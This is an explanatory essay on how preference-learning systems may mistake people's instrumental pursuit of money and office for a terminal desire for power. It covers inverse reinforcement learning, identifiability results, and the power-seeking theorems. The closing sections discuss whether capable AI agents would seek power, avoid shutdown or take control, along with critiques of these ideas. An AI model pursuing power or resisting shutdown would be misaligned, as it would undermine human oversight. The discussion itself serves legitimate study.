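# Mistaking humans' instrumental pursuit of money and influence for a terminal desire for power

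## Wanting power as a means or as an end, and how a machine infers either

People seek money, office and influence mostly because these help them get something else, though some may also want power for its own sake. The same act can come from either motive or any mixture of the two. Suppose a nurse, Ruth, accepts a post as ward manager, with authority over two dozen colleagues' shifts and leave, and over hiring. She may like being in charge, or she may have watched understaffed night shifts go wrong for years and know that only the manager can change the rota.

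Ruth's friends could probably guess which it is, but some AI systems have to infer it from data. Such a system, here called a learner, infers what people value from records of what they do or choose, and engineers then use the result to decide what the system should do for those people. A learner whose data show many people seeking positions of authority may infer that people want authority for its own sake. If most of them want it for what it brings, the inference is wrong about most of them, and a system built on it will work to give them authority instead of the things they wanted it for.

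### Power, means and ends

In *Power*, Bertrand Russell (1938) defined power as the production of intended effects. This definition is broad enough to cover a farmer draining a field, so Russell separated power over human beings from power over matter and dealt mainly with the former. He held that people can influence others by physical force, by rewards and punishments such as giving or withholding a job, or by influencing their opinions. In what follows, power means the ability to determine outcomes, especially other people's outcomes. Money, office and influence are forms or sources of power.

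These forms of power convert into one another, which is why Russell compared power to energy. Wealth can pay for a campaign, a campaign can win an office, and an office can direct money. This helps explain why power is so widely useful. Almost any goal gives a person a reason to want some power, whatever their character. Russell argued that any desire a person cannot satisfy at once brings with it a wish for the ability to satisfy it, so even someone who loves a neighbour will want the power to make that neighbour happy.

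Russell then distinguished between desiring power as a means and desiring it as an end. A man who desires power as a means first has some other desire and then wishes he were in a position to achieve it, while a man who desires power as an end chooses his objective by how likely he is to secure it. His example was politics, where one man enters public life because he wants certain measures enacted, and another wants only personal success and adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring it.

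An instrumental desire is for something as a means to something else, while a terminal desire is for something as an end. (Philosophers and economists often write "intrinsic" for "terminal".) The two can coexist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) defines a terminal desire as wanting something at least partly for its own sake, and gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. Ruth, too, may want her post in both ways, so it is useful to ask how much she would still want it if it stopped being useful to her.

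Instrumental desires also depend on beliefs. According to the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who wants one thing and comes to believe that a second would make it more likely will want the second too, and more strongly the more useful it seems. If Ruth learned that the finance department sets the rota and the ward manager only signs it, an instrumental desire for the post should fade, but a terminal desire for authority over her colleagues would remain.

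People can also come to want as an end what they first wanted as a means. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since its whole worth lies in what it will buy. Yet in many people the desire to possess money becomes stronger than the desire to use it, and keeps growing as the wants it once served fall away. Mill thought the same of power and fame, except that these also bring some immediate pleasure of their own. He still held that their strongest natural attraction was "the immense aid they give to the attainment of our other wishes". If he was right, a person may seek office as a means at thirty and as an end at sixty without any visible change in conduct, and a learner that averages over her career will not describe her motives accurately at either age.

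### What "wanting power" runs together

Russell's careerist doesn't clearly want power as an end, since "personal success" might mean a salary or a famous name rather than command over others. The economist Anthony Downs modelled such politicians in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). He assumed that parties are teams of men who seek office solely to enjoy the income, prestige and power that go with it, and concluded that they formulate policies to win office rather than seek office to carry out policies. Such a politician has no attachment to his programme, but if he is after the salary, office is a means for him, just as it is for the reformer.

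The phrase "wanting power" can cover several different desires. People are drawn to high positions partly by the goods that come with them, such as pay and prestige, and partly by autonomy, meaning control over their own outcomes and freedom from interference. They may also be drawn by influence over the outcomes of others, which is power in the sense used here. Ruth's promotion gives her all three. She earns more, nobody else decides which nights she works, and she decides which nights other people work.

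In *Who wants Power?*, the economists Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) draw similar distinctions. They find that earlier research has used the word "power" for a general capacity to bring about change, the ability to affect other people's outcomes, and the ability to impose an outcome on people whose interests conflict with one's own. Their own study covers only the second. They grant that autonomy is a strong motive in many situations, but say that it differs fundamentally from a desire to influence others and that the two can draw people to different roles. For example, a self-employed translator has a good deal of autonomy but nobody to command, while a junior army officer commands thirty people but cannot choose where to sleep.

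Outside such contrived pairs, the motives tend to occur together, which makes them hard to separate in practice. Gomez-Martinez and Herz point out that exercising power almost always has some instrumental value, so surveys and ordinary observation pick up both kinds of motive at once. A learner that counts promotions, for example, combines pay, freedom and command in a single figure. Laboratory experiments have tested whether anybody still wants influence over others when it has no instrumental value.

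### Rewards and values

The distinction between means and ends has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent should act to collect the most reward over time. A small version of Ruth's case can introduce the vocabulary.

A setting, or environment, consists of states, the actions available in each state, and what those actions lead to. Suppose Ruth's setting has three states and each step lasts a year. In the first state, she is a staff nurse. In the second, she is ward manager. In the third, the hospital has adopted a safe night rota, so Ruth has gone back to bedside nursing for good. As a nurse, she can decline the manager's post and stay a nurse, or accept it and become manager the next year. As manager, she can keep things as they are, or push the new rota through and reach the third state the year after. Pushing always works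 in this example, but a more realistic setting would include a probability for each result.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Two examples are "accept, then push the rota through" and "accept, then keep things as they are".

A reward function gives each state a number for how much the person wants it as an end. Suppose Ruth is the reformer. Ordinary nursing gets 0. The manager's post gets −1, because she finds the meetings and paperwork tedious. The ward with its new rota gets 1 every year from then on.

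Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a reward due in one year counts for 90% of the same reward now, and one due in two years counts for 81%. Discounting also keeps an endless stream of rewards from adding up to infinity.

The value function, finally, gives the total discounted reward a person can expect from a state onward if she acts as well as she can from there. When every action has a certain result, it obeys a short rule:

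V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × V(s′)

In this rule, r(s) is the reward of the present state and s′ is the state that the best action leads to. The values are easiest to calculate backwards from the last state. The new rota is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The manager's post is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so nursing is worth 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Ruth accepts the post, because declining it every year would bring her 0.

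Suppose the hospital offers the same kind of post to Owen, a nurse on the next ward. He has no interest in rotas but enjoys running things. His reward function gives 1 to being manager and 0 to everything else, so his best policy is to accept the post and stay in it.

| State | Ruth's reward | Ruth's value | Owen's reward | Owen's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff nurse | 0 | 7.2 | 0 | 9 |
| Ward manager | −1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
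| New rota, back at the bedside | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Ruth and Owen both accept the promotion, and both put a higher value on the manager's post than on nursing. Only their reward columns differ in kind. Ruth gives the post the lowest reward of the three states, but she still has an excellent reason to take it, because a state's value includes the rewards of the states it leads to as well as its own. In this toy hospital their behavior would differ later, when Ruth steps down and Owen does not, though there are formal limits on what can be inferred from even a complete record of conduct in one setting.

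### How a learner gets a reward function

Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to produce behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner starts with a description of the setting, a record of what the person did in it, and an assumption about how people choose. It then searches for a reward function that would explain the person's actions.

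The learner's inferences depend heavily on how it assumes people choose. The simplest assumption is that they always act optimally, which they don't. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) presents the assumption that was most popular at the time, that people take better actions more often than worse ones but don't always take the best. Under this assumption, a single mistake doesn't force the learner to adopt a bizarre theory of what the person wants.

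The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses self-driving cars to explain why a learner would infer the reward behind human behaviour rather than simply copy the behaviour. The learner estimates from records of human driving how heavily different features of a situation should count in the reward, and can then use standard reinforcement learning to work out how to drive. The article quotes Ng and Stuart Russell's argument that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transferability matters for power because a means may stop working when circumstances change, even though the end is still worth pursuing. A learner that has mistaken the means for an end will keep pursuing it anyway.

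The other main route is to ask people to choose. The learner presents two short stretches of behaviour, each a sequence of states and actions, and the person picks the one they prefer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe the usual method. The learner assumes that a person picks stretch A over stretch B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

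R adds up the rewards along a stretch, and σ, the logistic function, turns the difference between two stretches' totals into the probability that a person chooses one over the other. If the totals are equal, each stretch has an even chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the stretch with the higher total has a probability of about 0.73, and if they differ by 3, about 0.95. The learner adjusts its reward function until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include what happens after a stretch ends, although the person choosing may be considering it.

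### Value recorded as reward

The learner's error is to record value as reward, which Marklund and colleagues call conflation. The learned reward function should score only ends, but it includes some of the value function, so it also scores means as ends. In Ruth's case, complete conflation would replace her true rewards of 0, −1 and 1 with 7.2, 8 and 10. A post she finds tedious would then appear to be something she wants for itself, and wants more than nursing. Partial conflation would move her rewards part of the way toward those values.

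Marklund and colleagues give an everyday example in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them for her health, and perhaps dislikes the taste, it would do better to find her a healthier ice cream. Ruth's assistant is in the same position. For a reformer, it should help make the case for the new rota and, ideally, find a way to get the rota without the promotion. For Owen, it should look out for the next post up.

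A designer also has to decide whether an AI system should serve a human desire for power. One designer might preserve the desire because people's ends are their own business. Another might filter it out as too dangerous to pass on to a capable machine. Mill took a position in between. He would tolerate the acquired desires for money, power and fame until they did more harm than good to the general happiness, and he noted that they often make a person noxious to others. All of these policies presuppose that the desire exists. If the system has mistaken a means for an end, preserving the supposed desire makes it pursue authority on behalf of people who only wanted what authority could get them. Filtering it out may do no harm, provided the filter leaves Ruth the authority she needs to change the rota. But a designer who attributes every sign of the desire to this mistake will misdescribe Owen,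 who really does want to run the ward. The designer therefore needs to know whether the data describe someone like Ruth or someone like Owen before choosing to preserve or filter the desire.

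## Evidence from watching one person in one setting

In a small town, only the person who holds office can build a clinic, and whoever holds office must build it. Anyone who stands for office wins, but the time and trouble of standing have a value of −2. Mara values the clinic at 10 and office at 0, while Edith values office at 10 and the clinic at 0. Each gets 10 − 2 = 8 from standing and 0 from staying at home, so each stands, takes office and builds the clinic.

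A learner would see the same behavior whether it watched Mara or Edith. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the two women would also act alike in every later election of the same kind. Ruth and Owen eventually acted differently, but only because a ward manager could choose whether to push the new rota through, and the town's officeholder has no such choice.

Mara and Edith are only two possibilities among many. If a woman values office at x and the clinic at y, standing is worthwhile for her whenever x + y is more than 2. She might value each at 5, or she might love office, at 14, and dislike clinics, at −4. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this kind of ambiguity to the fact that people can have different reasons for doing the same thing, and say we should expect it to be irreducible.

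### What optimal behaviour rules out

The condition x + y ≥ 2 is a small case of a general result. If a person acts optimally, then in every state her action must bring at least as much total reward as any alternative. Each comparison gives the learner an inequality, and usually many reward functions satisfy all of them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the whole set of reward functions that fit a given policy, and called this multiplicity "degeneracy". The set always includes a useless reward function that is zero everywhere. As The Gradient points out, every policy is optimal for it, so the person's behaviour is always consistent with her wanting nothing at all.

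Ruth's hospital shows what a complete record can and can't establish. Her yearly reward is n for nursing, m for managing and r for the ward with its new rota. As manager, she pushes the rota through, which brings m now and r every year afterwards, a discounted total of m + 9r at a discount factor of 0.9. Keeping the post for good would bring 10m, so her choice implies that r ≥ m. As a nurse, she accepts the post when she could have nursed for ever, which implies that m + 9r ≥ 10n.

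These two inequalities rule out Owen's rewards of 0, 1 and 0, which violate the first, so the learner can tell that Ruth doesn't share them. But her true rewards of 0, −1 and 1 satisfy both, and so do 0, 0.9 and 1, which would describe a woman who enjoys running the ward almost as much as she values the new rota. The conflated rewards of 7.2, 8 and 10 also satisfy both, so a learner could make the whole mistake and still explain everything Ruth did.

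Ng and Stuart Russell proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, one that makes it look as much better than its alternatives as possible. This rules out the zero reward but doesn't identify Mara's reward. If no reward can exceed 10, standing looks best when office and the clinic are both set at 10, which describes neither woman. Preferring rewards that score as few things as possible would narrow the choice to office alone or the clinic alone, but wouldn't favour either.

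### Bonuses that cancel

Some changes to a reward function make no difference to the best behaviour in any setting. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the changes that have this property, now known as potential shaping. The idea is easiest to state when rewards attach to steps from one state to the next. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, its potential, with 0 for any state where the story ends. In the notation of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the new reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ is

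R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where R₁ is the old reward and γ is the discount factor. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that being in office has a potential of 10, while every other state has a potential of 0. Entering office then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving it incurs a charge of 10. Each step that begins and ends in office incurs a small charge of 1, since 9 − 10 = −1.

A politician who enters office and leaves a year later gets 9 on entering and loses 10 on leaving, which discounting reduces to 9, so her total is 0. If she stays an extra year, she gets 9, loses 0.9 for the extra year and loses 8.1 on leaving, which again comes to 0. If she never leaves, her yearly losses of 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 9 and cancel the 9 she got on entering. Since the shaping adds the same total to every career, it gives her no reason to prefer one to another.

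In this town, shaping can even turn Mara's reward function into Edith's. Suppose the term of office ends when the clinic opens. We give office a potential of 10 and leave out discounting for simplicity.

| Step | Mara's reward | Shaping | Mara's reward after shaping | Edith's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand and take office | −2 | +10 | 8 | 8 |
| Build the clinic and leave office | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

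The last two columns match because building the clinic is the only way out of office. The shaped reward subtracts 10 for leaving by any route, whereas Edith's reward has no such penalty. If the mayor could resign without building anything, the shaped reward would give −10 for resigning and 0 for building, so building would still be the better choice, as Mara would want. Edith would be indifferent between the two because she already has what she wanted. A learner that arrives at a properly shaped version of Mara's reward therefore does her no harm, even if the numbers look odd.

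A standing reward for being in office is a much worse mistake, because nothing later cancels it. Under Ruth's true rewards at the hospital, pushing the rota through as manager is worth 8, and staying in the post for good is worth −10. Suppose the learner wrongly adds 3 to her reward for every year as manager, raising it from −1 to 2. Pushing the rota through is then worth 2 + 9 = 11, but staying for good is worth 20. A system working from this reward would advise Ruth to keep a job she finds tedious and to leave the night shifts as they are.

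If the learner had instead given the manager's post a potential of 3, pushing would be worth 5 and staying −13. Both figures are 3 lower than the true ones, so the gap between them is still 18 and the advice is still to push.

A learner can easily make the worse mistake. If its reward function has one number per state, like those in Ruth's and Owen's table, it cannot represent a penalty for leaving office. When such a learner credits office with the value of what it leads to, it records that value as a reward for every year in office. Ruth's conduct at least limits the error, since a yearly bonus of more than 2 would contradict her decision to step down. Mara never gets the chance to step down early, so her conduct sets no upper limit on the reward the learner may assign to her holding office.

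### People who choose with some randomness

So far Mara, Edith and Ruth have always taken their best action. Occasional lapses would give the learner more information, because a person who nearly always picks one option presumably prefers it more strongly than a person who picks it slightly over half the time. If the learner knows how the strength of a preference affects how often a person acts on it, it can measure how much better one action is than another. One might hope that this information would separate means from ends.

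Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how far it goes. They assumed a person who looks ahead and takes better actions more often, with a known amount of randomness λ. They also gave the learner perfect knowledge of the setting and of how often the person takes each action in each state. They then proved that one can choose any value function v whatever and find exactly one reward function that goes with it and produces the observed behaviour:

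f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, π(a|s) is how often the person takes that action there, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the states the action may lead to. The person's behaviour determines the first term but gives no information about v, which the other two terms depend on.

Their theorem covers endless settings with discounting, but they show that the same freedom exists over a fixed number of steps, which suits the town. Suppose that the learner watches Mara through thousands of identical elections and that she stays at home in about one out of 3,000. With λ = 1, this means that standing beats staying at home by 8, counting everything that follows from it. Set the reward for staying at home at 0 and again leave out discounting. The formula then gives

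reward for standing = 8 − v(office)

reward for building the clinic = v(office)

If the learner chooses 10 for the value of being in office, it gets −2 for standing and 10 for the clinic, which are Mara's values. If it chooses 0, it gets 8 for standing and 0 for the clinic, which are Edith's values. If it chooses −4, it gets the values of the woman who dislikes clinics and loves office. All three women stay at home equally often.

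Counting gives some intuition for the result. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function contains n × k numbers. The action frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers undetermined, which are the values of the n states.

Extra assumptions can remove this freedom in some settings. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour fixes a reward function up to an added constant, for example when the rewards stay the same over time and the person faces a known deadline. Near a deadline, a means has little time left to be useful, so choices depend more on immediate reward. But the person also needs enough varied ways of dividing her time among the states. Mara has one choice, and however many times she makes it, an observer can learn only one number from its frequency, the combined value to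 her of office and the clinic.

Skalse and colleagues found a further ambiguity when they allowed rewards to depend on how an action turns out. Even if the learner knows how random a person's choices are, it can shift reward between an action's possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. Take a candidate who wins half the time. Standing has an average reward of 5 if winning is worth 10 and losing 0, but also if winning is worth 0 and losing 10, as it might be for someone who enjoys the campaign and dreads the job. The learner can't infer from her decision to stand which reward is hers. If her opponent withdrew and she was certain to win, standing would be worth 10 under the first reward and nothing under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when an action's consequences change, the learned reward for that action can be any number.

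If a person always acts optimally, a learner can infer little about the rewards in states she never visits, only that going there would not have been better than what she did. A lifelong politician's record therefore gives little evidence of how much she would have enjoyed private life.

Skalse and colleagues emphasise that a system which needs only an optimal policy can tolerate most of these ambiguities, as long as the setting stays fixed. A system deciding whether Mara should stand in this town would do equally well with Edith's reward. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone reads the reward as a description of what Mara wants, or uses it where office and clinics no longer come together. Cao and colleagues prove that watching behaviour in two sufficiently different settings can determine the reward up to a constant.

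Work published in 2026 has not changed this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for rewards built from a fixed list of weighted features, the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This is faster than earlier guarantees, but the error measure does not count changes in the reward that leave behaviour the same. In Mara's case, the learner would quickly get a precise estimate of the sum of x and y, but would know no more about how to divide it between them than it did at the start.

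In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) considered people who are still finding out what works, such as someone who tries different genres before realising that she likes thrillers. They first assumed only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice disappears over time. An observer can then find her best action by the very crude method of assigning all the reward to whatever she did last. This treats her latest act as an end in itself, and it predicts good actions because she is getting better at choosing them. But they proved that no method can guarantee finding the reward behind her actions under this assumption. They obtained better guarantees for people who choose with a known kind of randomness around steadily improving estimates. In settings with several states, though, their method recovers the value of each action,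 including everything that follows from it, so means and ends are still mixed together.

### Wrong assumptions about the person

The theorems above assume that the learner knows how a person's desires lead to her behaviour. In practice it has to use a model of this relationship, and Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model is free of error. They cite experiments in which wrong models produced large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate ones produced smaller errors. Certain errors in the model make the learner more likely to reach the same wrong conclusion about power, that a person wants office for its own sake.

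The most direct route is to assume that people don't look ahead. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly do this by treating the frequency of an action as a measure of its immediate reward. In their formula, this means setting the value function to a constant. Applied to Mara, this assumption gives running for office a reward 8 higher than staying at home, and gives the clinic no reward. The learner therefore models Mara as Edith, because an immediate reward is the only way it can explain why someone assumed to ignore the future would go to the trouble of running.

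A learner can also be wrong about what a person knows. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. If the learner assumes that she knew it was closed, it may conclude that she wanted a walk. They also describe someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. He may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Similarly, suppose the finance department sets the rota and Ruth hasn't found out. If the learner has this information and assumes that she does too, the obvious inference is that she took the job because she likes being in charge, since the job can't improve the night shifts.

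Mistakes about what a person can do have a similar effect. If the learner wrongly assumes that any resident of the town could build a clinic for free, it can explain why Mara paid 2 to stand for office only by inferring that office itself is worth at least 2 to her.

Habit and forgetfulness make goals harder to infer because they produce behaviour that serves no purpose. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner that infers goals from someone's keystrokes. If the person keeps forgetting her passwords, the learner may infer that she enjoys resetting them. Similarly, if a councillor stands for a sixth term because she has always stood, the learner could infer a strong and enduring desire for office, even though she might be relieved to lose.

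Steinhardt and Evans also ran a small simulation of procrastination. A woman has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. The first model treats her as acting optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to the finished task being worth less to her than the trouble of doing it. When she does the task, the estimate returns to roughly where it began, because the model now attributes her whole week to noise. The second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give extra weight to what is immediate and so keep postponing unpleasant things they mean to do. This model never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task.

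An officeholder who can choose when to act may procrastinate too. Suppose a reformer wins office, dreads the fight over her main bill and puts it off until the last month of her term. For most of the term, the first kind of learner would observe someone who worked hard to win office and then did nothing with it, which is what it would predict for someone who wanted only the office.

Long plans make a person's goals hard to infer even when she doesn't procrastinate. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does something boring for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that models her as enjoying boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner that correctly represents her goal could be right every time, but a few small errors in its model of her plan would make its predictions worse than the first learner's. Engineers who select learners by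 how well they predict actions may therefore choose the one that is wrong about what she wants. The pursuit of power also involves long plans, as when a politician spends years raising money, attending dinners and collecting endorsements for the sake of a handful of votes.

Someone might object that the details of her conduct would reveal the plan. A politician who cares about one bill will court the members of the relevant committee, and a learner that knew about the bill could predict whom she invites to dinner. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they argue from the history of language modelling that a theory can be right about the underlying mechanism and still predict less accurately than a model that ignores it. Linguistic theory gives sentences a tree structure, yet models that ignored the trees and looked only at short runs of words were better at predicting the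 next word.

The available records make the problem worse because they often include the means but not the end. A website may log a student reading course notes every evening but have no record that she passed the exam and got an internship. A learner might have all of a politician's fundraising emails but nothing about the clinic that opened four years later.

### Whether simplicity can settle it

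Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't solve the problem of assuming a wrong model of a person by inferring the model along with the reward, even with unlimited data. The learner they consider would choose the simplest combination of desires and ways of acting on them that fits the person's behaviour.

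They represent a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her skill, biases and blunders. Their first, almost trivial result is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. For example, Mara could hate clinics and bungle every attempt to avoid building one. Unlike the ambiguities above, this one may remain even when the learner watches the person in many settings, because the planner could be bungling in all of them.

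Preferring simpler explanations does not exclude such stories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Any pair that fits must generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. They then construct some absurd pairs that are barely more complex than the behaviour. One combines a zero reward with a planner that performs the observed behaviour whatever the reward is, which describes a person who acts purely from habit and wants nothing. Another has a reward of 1 for each thing the person actually does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. On this account, a politician wants every handshake, leaflet and committee meeting for its own sake. This is the most extreme way to mistake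 instrumental goals for terminal ones, and it is among the simplest explanations available.

A third construction starts with a sensible account of Mara, negates her reward function, and gives her a planner that negates it back before acting. In this version, she wants there to be no clinic and reliably does the worst she can by her own standards. Describing this takes only a few more symbols than the sensible account, so simplicity is little help in choosing between what she wants and its exact opposite.

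The remaining step is to show that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and give qualitative arguments. A sensible account has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An adequate planner would need to include this effect and classify it as a bias, but not classify paying more for better chocolate as one. Behaviour alone doesn't determine what counts as a bias. People also disagree about this across cultures, and sometimes with their own earlier judgments.

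This step is weaker than the others. A sensible account may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and the account's complexity counts against it only if a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. If people act from desires filtered through biases, then describing those desires and biases might be the shortest way to generate what they do. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, since they must include the same description to reproduce the behaviour. But a difference of a few symbols is weak evidence of what somebody wants, and choosing another programming language could reverse it.

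Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People regularly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. The impossibility result applies to people as well as machines, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them would let a learner infer the rest. A later post, *Preferences and biases the information argument*, suggests that a learner that understands human concepts well might need little more than an instruction to consult a collection of psychology research.

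Ordinary knowledge of this kind would quickly rule out the absurd pairs, since hardly anyone enjoys each leaflet for its own sake and nobody always sabotages all of her own aims. It would also correct many errors in the model of the person, because psychologists know a lot about procrastination and forgetting. But it would not distinguish Mara from Edith, because most voters could name a politician of each sort, and neither needs an unusual psychology to explain why she stood for office.

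Such knowledge can supply a starting estimate of how common each type is. Suppose the learner knows that three in ten candidates are like Edith and the rest are like Mara. It then watches one candidate stand for office. Both types stand equally often, so the chance that she is like Edith is still three in ten, and would be even after a hundred elections. The learner would need to get its estimate from other people, or from seeing her in a setting where pursuing office and pursuing the clinic would lead to different choices.

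## Evidence pooled from many people with different goals

A learner that can't tell whether Mara wants office for itself might watch many candidates to find out how many do, and then treat her as a typical candidate. This is difficult because nearly everyone has some use for money and influence, so nearly everyone's record includes some pursuit of them.

A request for a higher salary is poor evidence that someone wants money for its own sake, because they may want to pay off a mortgage, put a nephew through college or stop working at fifty-five. A bid for a rare stamp is good evidence that the bidder likes stamps, since people who don't care for stamps rarely bid for them.

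A convergent instrumental goal is one that is useful for a very wide range of further goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains that the idea interests people who try to predict behaviour because they may be able to say what an agent will seek along the way without knowing its final goals. Most of this literature concerns artificial agents, because some researchers fear that capable ones will seek power over people, but the reasoning applies to any agent with goals. A learner instead has to infer goals from conduct, and it can't tell which goal a person has if most goals lead to the same conduct.

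### Usefulness averaged over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into mathematics. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, on average, over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the value of state s to an agent with reward function R that acts as well as it can. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front converts the discounted total into roughly an average reward per time step, which stops it from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

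Suppose a young woman is about to choose one of three lives permanently: running the family bakery, sailing, or breeding horses. She can run the bakery without money, but she needs money for the other two. An observer who knows nothing about her tastes might give each life a reward drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1. The bakery is then worth 1/2 on average, so her power without money is 1/2. With money she can choose the best of the three, which is worth 3/4 on average. If money opened a hundred lives to her, her power would be about 0.99.

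This calculation excludes any reward she gets from simply having money, so the 3/4 measures only how useful money is for getting other things. A learner that mistakes instrumental value for terminal value would treat the same 3/4 as the value people place on money for its own sake.

The figures depend on the random draw. An observer who knew that she loved baking would find that money added nothing. Turner and colleagues therefore proved results about "most" reward functions, using a special definition of "most". They start with any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each option.

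*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different utilities, such as 10, 5 and 0, to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a piece of fruit does in the other four, so most assignments favour survival.

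The general theorems likewise compare two positions, where one's options include a copy of the other's, as the three lives open to the woman with money include a copy of the one life open to her without it. Turner and colleagues proved that the position with more options has more power than the other in at least as many shuffles as it has less. Moving toward it is also optimal at least as often as moving toward the other, provided that what follows each position can be reached only by that move. Turner and Tadepalli showed that such results hold even for agents that don't act optimally, as long as changing their goals in the right way would redirect their decisions, which is true of many agents that learn by trial and error. This makes the results somewhat more relevant to people.

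It isn't true by definition that most goals favor the action leading to more power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a counterexample in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action with less power is optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. Gaining power first can be a detour. A rich banker has many options, including entering a monastery, but someone who wants to be a monk has no reason to go into banking first.

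The measure also covers more than power over other people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Money is often similar, since one person's savings needn't reduce what the neighbours can do. A council seat is different because only one candidate can win it.

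### Random goals and real ones

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems support the conclusion many of their readers care about, that advanced AI would take control from humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that usually appear together: that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. He is sure that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. The claim that agents will pursue extreme forms of power needs a further argument, since most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing.

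Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a person who robs old ladies, but we learn little about Thorstad from this, because he acts on the values he has and could not easily have ended up with the swapped ones. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would produce many more shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

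Thorstad's third objection is that the result depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. In many of these models shutdown is a single state, which is why few shuffles favour it. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Most shuffles then favour Dreamland, though nothing important has changed. Similarly, if a modeller treats retirement as one outcome and a political career as leading to fifty, politics looks powerful. Dividing retirement into a thousand outcomes, one for each book the retired person might read last, reverses the result.

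In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design artificial agents, even though designers will try to choose good goals. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some of the shuffled goals may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

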